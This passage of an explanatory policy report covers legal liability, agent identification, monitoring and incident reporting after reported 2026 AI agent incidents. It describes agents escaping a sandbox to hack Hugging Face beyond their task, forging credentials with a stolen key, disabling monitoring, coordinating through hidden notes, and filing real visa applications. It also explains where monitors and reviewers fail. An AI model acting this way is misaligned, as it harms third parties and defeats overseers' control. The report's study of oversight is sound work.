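Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want to settle who is responsible before an agent acts. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority to act. They call this uncertainty the "legal attribution gap".

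The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would record each agent in a register and attach it to at least one identified legal person, such as a company. The agent would also carry its legal terms in a form that software can apply. Before an act took effect, the system would check it against those terms and the relevant law. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority, a power the paper describes as a legal kill switch.

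In the invented case, Tom could look up the agent and find the marketing company. The register would also help if several parties had contributed, because their agreed terms could state in advance who answers for what. It wouldn't give Marta any money, though it might make the risk easier to insure.

The check before each act would be less useful to Tom. A computer can easily enforce a rule such as "spend no more than 100 euros", but to stop the article it would have to establish that no rival had paid Tom, which might take a lawyer weeks. Blycha and colleagues want the law to operate at the speed of agents, but some legal questions depend on facts that nobody can establish that quickly.

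Agents outside the system are a more serious problem, which the paper lists among its limits. The Matplotlib operator, for example, probably would not have registered. The reply is that businesses and websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That might work for a bank, which already checks its customers, but it is harder for a free blog or a wiki, where an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person.

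Blycha and colleagues also leave open who would govern the register, what its legal basis would be and how well the design would work in practice. AULA is best seen as a detailed proposal for businesses that already want to identify themselves, and it does least about people who don't.

### Relying on existing law

Many lawyers think courts can handle agents with existing rules. Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the law of agency, under which a person who acts through a representative is responsible for what the representative does on their behalf. They argue that people who use AI should likewise be responsible when its risks turn into harm. Since an AI agent has no intentions, they would judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done in its place.

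That is a good answer to the problem of the unread article. Instead of proving what Marta believed, Tom would show that a reasonable person would have checked before accusing an accountant of taking bribes. The approach also gives the marketing company no advantage from using an agent instead of an employee. The Institute for Law & AI's objection still applies to employer-style liability, because a court must decide that the agent's conduct was legally wrongful. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court can also judge the humans directly, by asking whether they used the agent carelessly.

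Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to hold them accountable while governments debate new rules. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes his view that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general". Clarkson's firm would benefit from more lawsuits, but he is right that these laws are available now.

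Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued that relying on such cases is premature because norms for AI are still forming. He also worried that different rules in each state would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a federal ban on state AI regulation would remove emerging accountability and put nothing in its place. The incidents of 2026 make waiting harder to defend, but courts still need some idea of what careful conduct looks like.

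#### Fault or no fault

People who favour existing law still disagree about whether a victim should have to prove carelessness. Lawyers often explain negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm that it would prevent. A precaution that costs B is one that a careful person takes if

B < P × L

where P is how much the precaution reduces the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss.

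Suppose the marketing company's agents publish 10,000 articles a day, and one in 100,000 defames somebody, at an average loss of $20,000. That is about one defamatory article every ten days, or an expected harm of $2,000 a day. A careful company would buy a filter that costs $500 a day and would prevent 80% of that harm, or $1,600. It wouldn't need to pay people to read every article, which might cost another $5,000 a day and would save at most the remaining $400.

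Under a negligence rule, a company with the filter owes nothing, and strangers bear $400 of losses every day that the company would have to pay under strict liability. The company would buy the same filter under either rule, but strict liability would also give it a reason to consider whether the last few hundred agents earn enough to cover the harm they do. Strict liability is therefore particularly relevant to fleets, whose total harm can be large even when each agent is fairly safe.

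*We should push for no fault liability* argues that under a negligence rule, a company's own research into the dangers of its model may later help prove it was careless, so the company has a reason not to do it. The paper also argues for rewarding companies for gathering information while standards of careful conduct are still missing. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, but they would need to know which tests a company should have run.

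Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals, for which owners can be strictly liable, even if they take every care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) makes a similar case. The comparison suits testing agents that can hack more than it suits running an agent that books hotel rooms. But Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current American law.

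Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it. This objection is serious for a small business like Marta's, but weaker for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can absorb many losses and control how it tests its models.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

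Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in Britain and the United States, but the offences depend on a person's state of mind. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no sign of such intent in the July breach. Careless or reckless test design would be a more natural accusation, but it isn't clearly an offence under the Act.

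The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Mishcon de Reya thinks it would ordinarily prohibit a human from doing what the agents did. But nobody at OpenAI directed the break-in, so it is uncertain how the statute applies.

Under both American and English law, convicting a company still requires a human with a guilty mind, as Tech Policy Press explains. American law can hold a corporation responsible for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and for its benefit, while English law requires a senior manager acting within his or her authority. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Calo doubts that a prosecution over the breach would succeed, because the company would have to be "at least reckless". He describes this as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway.

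OpenAI resumed its tests in July even though its responders had already seen the agents misbehave. A prosecutor could use this to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger. But knowing that agents have misused an internal service falls short of being substantially certain that they will break into another company.

Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. If a human employee had written this, it would be strong evidence against the employer. *We should push for no fault liability* proposes that where the law depends on intent, courts should ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. That would close the gap, but a conviction would then depend on how a model's text is interpreted. Wijk and colleagues found such interpretation unreliable even with direct access to the transcripts.

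The intent requirement is no obstacle when people use agents as weapons. Humans chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the problem was reaching those people. But the same laws may catch well-meaning defenders. Mishcon de Reya warns that a company that pursues an attacker beyond its own systems may commit unauthorised access, and would have to hope that prosecutors choose not to charge it.

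### Negligence after the first incidents

A civil claim for negligence is more promising than a criminal prosecution, because it doesn't require intent and the standard of proof is lower. The victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused reasonably foreseeable harm.

The first defendant has an advantage in arguing that the harm wasn't foreseeable. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP, in a report republished by eNCA, that the rules are "all a bit unwritten" because no agent had previously broken out of a sandbox and hacked other people. Calo thinks OpenAI could use the lack of precedent in its defence but later defendants couldn't. After July 2026, it shouldn't be hard to prove that such an incident was foreseeable.

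Blycha and colleagues take this further, relying on cases in which the defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), for example, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the workers' employer was liable. By the same reasoning, a deployer can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted its agent's particular move, because the agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

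Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. If the court describes it as "agents exceed their instructions", almost everything in the earlier sections was foreseeable, and Marta should have expected some trouble. If the description is "an agent invents an accusation against a named critic", the Matplotlib case from February 2026 is similar, but a small business may never have heard of it, while a large developer would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

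Courts in many countries also restrict negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses, which affects typical agent cases. The five Lisbon guesthouses lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so a careless deployer might owe them nothing in negligence.

The few decisions about AI so far point towards holding companies responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite two. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening had acted as the employer's agent. The "agent" in that claim was the company itself, and the court did not decide whether the claim was true. Neither decision dealt with an agent that harmed a complete stranger.

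### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the key provision.

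If Tom sued in California, none of the defendants (the developer, the marketing company and Marta) could defend themselves by arguing that the agent had acted by itself. The law's wording doesn't stop them from blaming one another. It also doesn't create a new right to sue, so Tom would still need a ground such as defamation and would have to prove whatever fault that ground requires. Marta could argue, for example, that she had been careful. A court would still have to decide which person or company should pay.

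Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relies on the provision in its lawsuit against OpenAI, dated 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer-crime statute, which covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a system or causes such access. If OpenAI replied that the agents had done the hacking by themselves, LASST would cite section 1714.46 to block that defence. LASST would still have to meet the statute's "knowingly" requirement, because blocking the defence would not show that OpenAI knew about the break-in.

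### Product liability in Europe

The EU is making it easier to sue over defective software. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that in deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A developer may therefore be liable for behaviour that appears only after the sale.

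The directive would do little for most of the victims described so far. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of personal data files, but not for a damaged reputation or a purely financial loss, so Tom and the guesthouses would get nothing. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, because it is a company. It would be more useful to someone whose agent deleted their family photographs.

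A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European in Tom's position therefore still relies on national law, and may have to prove how an agent came to write an article even though the marketing company holds the records.

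### Official action since the breach

Officials in the United States have so far mostly asked questions and made allegations.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they want | Status in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states | OpenAI to keep its records and stop certain hacking tests | A written demand without a court order |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Answers about the incidents and the outside investigation | His deadline was 24 September |
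| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | A temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight | Part of a lawsuit that Florida began in June |
| 29 September | LASST | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents | No ruling reported |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which confirmed its investigation that day | Information about possible harm to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Open |
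| 16 November | California's attorney general | Safer testing, civil penalties and the surrender of profits | No ruling |

In their letter, the 15 attorneys general say that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Their most useful demand is probably that OpenAI preserve its documents, including any about earlier intrusions and about notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, because nobody could reconstruct what the agents did without such records. They warn that if a lawsuit followed, a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep them. They also ask the company to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity.

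Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He also asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. A letter from one senator can't compel a company to answer, but Blumenthal is also promoting a bill that would make independent audits mandatory. Auditors would then not need an invitation like the one Wijk and colleagues received.

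The FTC is investigating the whole industry, but Myrow (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such investigations can take years. Outside the United States, Australia has begun an inquiry into agents' access to government websites, and OpenAI has given the European Commission a report about the German wiki. At least eight American states are also suing OpenAI, but over harm to people who used ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

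#### California's lawsuit

California's civil case avoids some of the difficulties with criminal intent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its tests and by letting its agents into other parties' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

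Foreseeability is central to the complaint. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Associated Press reports a further allegation, that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. After such a disclosure, OpenAI would find it hard to claim in future cases that it couldn't have expected an agent to interfere with its supervisors.

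CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's objection that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem. The objection may be fair, but it is a risky defence on foreseeability. If every major developer has identified the problem, a court may ask why OpenAI didn't expect it, although much depends on whether the developers identified it before July.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

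The state wants each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay $2,500 per violation. Together they would owe $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as a violation, or about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. A court might use neither method and count misleading statements instead. The range shows how hard it is to apply a per-violation penalty to agents that take thousands of actions. An order to change its testing or give up profits might matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

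#### The nonprofit's lawsuit

LASST sued partly because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hadn't. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that his company wouldn't take legal action at that time, though two days later he urged lawmakers to consider new rules for this kind of risk. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed the company's inaction to "structural reasons".

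To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST has to show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that a group may rely on staff time spent countering a threat to its existing mission, provided that the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit itself. A court will have to decide whether three briefings about a hack at another company qualify.

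The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group also wants changes to development practices it considers unsafe. Those changes may be more valuable than the ban, because the ban would cover only knowing access, and OpenAI could obey it while failing to notice what its agents were doing.

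### What no court has decided

As of mid-November 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether a developer is liable when its agents break into a stranger's computers during a test. A court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts. It could consider only what OpenAI's employees knew, or also give some weight to what the agents wrote about their own conduct.

It is also unsettled how to divide responsibility when the developer and the party running the agent are different. This matters for the breaches that occurred during the contractor Irregular's tests, and for customers whose agents run on a commercial model. The cases against OpenAI may not settle the question, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent.

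No court has decided whether careless testing can be a public nuisance when the known damage affected a limited number of organisations. If California wins on that point, states could act before a catastrophe without waiting for a victim willing to sue, but if it loses, they may need new legislation to do so. California's new law on advanced AI didn't even require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

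A lawsuit can improve accountability even without a final judgment. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI could also settle before trial and might then agree to new safeguards while much of the evidence stayed private. Later victims still wouldn't know whether the law supported their claims.

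## Identifying agents, keeping records and monitoring them

Whatever the courts decide about liability, a victim has to show whose agent did the harm and what it did. In the German wiki case, volunteers had to work this out from invented names, server addresses and the kinds of questions the agents asked. In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed three ways to provide better evidence: agent identifiers, monitoring agents while they work, and logging their actions.

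### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a credential that shows others that an agent is acting. More useful versions also show who runs it. The identifier can link to an "agent card", which lists the agent's model, tools and permissions and the people and companies behind it. For example, if a regulator receives complaints about a financial scam and the payments carry identifiers, the regulator can look up the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

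In real-time monitoring, a program reads an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. It doesn't have to store anything, which matters to business customers who don't want a provider to hold copies of their secrets. But it has to classify each action immediately, so it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out passwords.

Logs help investigators answer questions that take longer to resolve. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer may need to keep them well after an agent has stopped, because its effects can appear late and another agent may continue its work. In July 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's agents handed its notes to a new agent with a larger budget. An investigator with only the new agent's log would have missed how the project began.

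Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose adding shared systems outside the agent. They compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, and argue that agents also need the equivalent of traffic lights and speed cameras. These systems would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with others, and help to repair harm. For example, a booking site might give agents a separate channel from human customers, or offer a rollback, which undoes what an agent has done. A rollback could cancel the five surplus reservations in Lisbon before the guesthouses turned anyone away, but it couldn't undo the effect of an article on people who had already read it.

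An identifier needs wide adoption because it is useful only if the sites that agents visit recognise it, whereas a rollback is useful even if only one company offers it.

### Who holds the information

The deployer would keep most of the information, and each website would keep a record of its own dealings with agents. A trusted intermediary could hold the responsible person's name and release it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. Car number plates work similarly, since anyone can write one down but only some people can look up the owner.

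Keeping these logs could greatly reduce users' privacy. A log of the Lisbon errand shows where the traveller will sleep on Friday and how much he is willing to pay. If the same agent also handles his banking, job applications and messages, one company holds records that used to be spread across dozens. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many records each reader can see and in how much detail. A regulator might see only totals at first, then records without names, and have to show a compelling need before learning who a user is.

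Identifiers could also give large platforms more power. If banks and shops turn away agents that lack a recognised identifier, people will have to use agents from companies those businesses trust, even if those agents don't suit them. Asking hosting providers to watch for unidentified agents has a similar drawback. A handful of companies rent out most of the world's computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

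A non-profit body could issue identifiers free of charge, as Let's Encrypt does for the certificates that secure websites. Sites could also ask for identifiers only where the stakes are high. Or they could let unidentified agents in, and a court could consider the missing identifier in any later case involving the user.

### How a website checks a signed request

Most software that visits a website identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short line of text that might name a browser, but anybody can write anything there. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) gives the example of Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Amazon accuses Comet of presenting itself as ordinary Chrome when an agent is using it. Sites can also use a file called robots.txt to request that automated programs stay away, but compliance is voluntary.

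Web Bot Auth is a proposed replacement for trusting visitors to identify themselves honestly. It lets a website verify which service sent a request, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. A check on the travel company's agent would work roughly as follows.

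1. The company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent asks for a page, the company's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. It attaches the signature, a list of the parts it signed and a pointer to the public key.
3. The booking site, or a security firm working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
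4. The site then decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

The signed parts normally include the booking site's address and an expiry time, so a thief who copies the request can't use it on another site or after it expires.

A toy example with an older signature method shows why the check works. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The software first reduces the request to a number, say 4. It then signs that number by raising 4 to the power of 7, dividing the result by 33 and keeping the remainder.

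4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. The booking site raises it to the power of 3, the exponent in the public key, and divides the result by 33.

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The site reduces the request to a number itself and also gets 4. The match shows the signer knew the private key. If somebody had altered the request in transit, the numbers would almost certainly differ. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long or a different kind of mathematics.

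Companies have started to sign their agents' requests, but only on a small scale. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some requests from one of its agents, and that Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as the address a request comes from. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, though few of the agent's requests carried a signature by the end of the month.

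### What a signature leaves open

A Google signature shows a site that the request came through Google. It doesn't name the user, so the site would have to ask Google who the user is. A signature like this would still have saved Hugging Face several days in July.

A missing signature means very little for now. Google doesn't sign every request, so an unsigned one may be genuine, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard* points out. Some agents also work inside the user's browser, where the user has already logged in. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services, warns that a site may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer.

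The agents most likely to do harm may be the least likely to identify themselves. A deployer can have its network sign everything its agents send, so the agents can't opt out. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July by a route the company hadn't intended, so their requests would probably have gone out unsigned. The agents that probed Epoch's website in October used the names of Epoch's staff.

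Keys can also be stolen. On 13 July, agents obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to forge administrator credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anyone who stole a Web Bot Auth key, which is a different kind of key from the one in that incident, could sign requests in the owner's name until the owner noticed and replaced it.

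Even a perfect identity check doesn't show that an agent has permission for what it is doing. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* separates identity from permission, and the security firm's customers set their own rules for agents that pass the identity check. Loosemore recommends that a service also check what the user allowed the agent to do, apply its own limits and send the user a receipt.

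Those extra checks help, but they could still miss the mistake in Lisbon. Suppose the traveller's permission covers one room for up to 240 euros. The agent presents it to six sites, and each finds a valid signature, a valid permission and a reasonable price. Detecting the problem would require a shared record of which permissions agents had already used, and whoever kept that record would know where many people were staying.

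Signatures may be more useful in court. Srinivasan notes that under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, liability under the main US computer-crime statute depends on whether someone got past a barrier, and that breaking a site's written rules isn't enough. A site that admits only signed agents has a clearer barrier. The victim would still have to meet the statute's intent requirements.

### Monitoring at four points

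The 2026 incidents show roughly how much the developer, deployer, hosting provider and affected site could each have noticed.

| Who monitors | What it could have seen | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI's agents writing that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task | Whatever the Matplotlib operator's agent did with other companies' models |
| Deployer | Every step of the agent that tried to plant malicious code during AISI's test | How the strangers on the other end were affected |
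| Hosting provider | Unusual activity in a customer's application | Who was behind it, and why |
| Affected site | The requests, messages or code that reached it | The agent's instructions and its activity on other sites |

A developer that runs its own model can monitor an agent most closely, because it can read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Before July, OpenAI monitored that reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most internal use of programming agents. But it admits that those monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so they couldn't have raised an alarm.

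A monitor that considers each agent separately can also miss the start of a joint effort. The unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note somewhere, usually as a reminder to itself. Other agents found it and realised they could use the same place to talk. A single note looks harmless, and only a monitor that compares many agents would detect a message board forming. Chan and colleagues had recommended combining information from several agents for similar reasons.

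A deployer may have complete records that nobody reads at the time, as AISI did.

Hosting providers usually know much less. On the way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal said that its own platform and the barriers between its customers had held, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That protected Modal's other customers, but it also meant there was little to trigger Modal's defences. Hosts are better placed to notice a very large fleet of agents, because it uses a lot of computing power.

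A site may not recognise a problem even when it has all its own records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department between May and August 2026. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form didn't load, so it found the real one. A department that handles millions of applications has no reason to be alarmed by 20 unfinished ones, which look much like those of people who gave up halfway. Anthropic had the transcripts and eventually reported the episode to the government.

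### False alarms

Monitoring a large fleet produces many alerts, even when the monitor is rarely wrong. The earlier fleet of 1,000 agents carries out 1,440,000 actions a day. If nearly all of these are harmless and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it will raise about 1,440 false alerts a day.

1,440,000 × 0.001 = 1,440 false alarms a day

There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so a false alarm would arrive every minute, day and night. (The few harmful actions make no real difference to this number.)

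In the earlier example, about 144 of the day's actions were harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of those, which is close to the 89% that Anthropic reported for its automated check on dangerous commands, it adds about 130 correct alerts. The share of alerts that are real is then

130 ÷ (130 + 1,440) ≈ 8%

About one in twelve alerts would point to a real problem. If each alert took five minutes to check, the day's alerts would take about 131 hours, which would occupy sixteen people on eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would probably also grow careless, as the testers who approved Claude Code's requests did over a single session.

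The alerts become even less reliable as agents become safer. If only 14 actions a day were harmful instead of 144, the monitor would raise almost as many alerts, but fewer than one in a hundred would flag a harmful action.

#### Using AI to review the alerts

To avoid hiring sixteen people to read alerts, most companies have another AI model screen them first. If the model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones, people would have 72 false alarms and about 117 real ones to read each day, which would take two people instead of sixteen. More than half of the alerts they read would be real problems, so they would have more reason to concentrate.

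Under this arrangement, about 27 harmful actions a day go unseen by anyone, because the monitor misses about 14 and the AI reviewer wrongly dismisses another 13. That may be acceptable for unwanted emails. But if one of the actions is the start of a break-in, the arrangement has failed when it was needed, although it would have more chances to catch the break-in at later steps.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges each alert independently of the monitor. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the monitor may repeat the monitor's mistakes and so dismiss fewer false alarms. One that runs on the same model as the agents may adopt their viewpoint, as happened when AI helped the outside investigators read OpenAI's transcripts. The reviewer also has to rely on the agents' logs, which the agents may have falsified.

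Careful AI review can also be expensive. The outside investigation of OpenAI spent roughly $300 on computing per transcript. At that rate, reading the 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic missed a breach would cost about $42 million, though many of them were probably shorter than the ones in that investigation.

### What the developers have promised

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, which it treats as potentially more dangerous, the requirement covers all tool use. Alerts automatically page researchers and security staff. After the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

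The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong in June, when staff saw a problem and let the test continue. If OpenAI had classed the 19 July alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause at 12:33, whereas the company took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. But staff who receive many severe alerts in a day will be under pressure to quickly dismiss them as false.

Neither CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on its investigation, nor the researchers from METR and Redwood tested the monitoring that OpenAI promised afterwards. A pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November could let outsiders check it.

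There is already some reason to doubt monitoring. California's complaint alleges that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, as saying that the industry hasn't solved monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require outside checks on large developers. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Until similar checks exist, the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's own figures.

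### Reporting incidents

Logs and alerts help outsiders only if somebody tells them what happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes near misses. This definition would cover the case in which a maintainer rejected malicious code from AISI's agent, while one limited to actual harm might not.

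#### OpenAI's framework

After Reuters reported on the German wiki, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September 2026. Researchers at OpenAI report misbehaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company intends to publish some cases before it finishes investigating them, and hopes others in the industry will adopt similar standards.

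OpenAI published six reports on the same day. In the oldest case, from October 2025, a model couldn't find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, so one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI disclosed the first case about eleven months after it happened and the second about five months after.

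OpenAI's framework is better than its earlier silence, but the company still decides what to publish. It said the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave, and it didn't present them as a complete list. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others made them public.

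#### The legal deadlines

Several governments already require large developers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Deadline | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days for a critical safety incident | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
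| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | 5 days for a serious security breach, 15 days for serious harm | In force for companies that signed it, including OpenAI |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

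A short reporting deadline does not shorten the time a company takes to discover an incident. Under a 72-hour rule, the Australian government would have heard about OpenAI's access to its Medicare portal 47 to 77 days after it happened, instead of 84.

#### What falls outside the rules

The thresholds for mandatory reporting may matter more than the deadlines. California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's threshold. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* finds that the breach would probably fall below the thresholds in New York and Illinois too, and that even a mandatory report needn't contain much more than a summary.

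OpenAI notified the European authorities about the breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The German wiki incident is harder to classify because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, thousands of unwanted posts don't fit neatly under either a security breach or serious harm.

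According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the United States had no federal standard for reporting AI incidents as of September. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a way to do so. Three federal agencies also published practices for handling incidents during training, but Hoefer notes that these are voluntary. Anthropic's bill would require reporting to the Department of Commerce and override some state laws on the subject.

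GovAI, a research organisation, wants the existing rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes sending serious cases to independent investigators, requiring developers to preserve specified records, and making it easier to attribute an agent's actions. Under such rules, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps the misbehaviour its staff saw in June.

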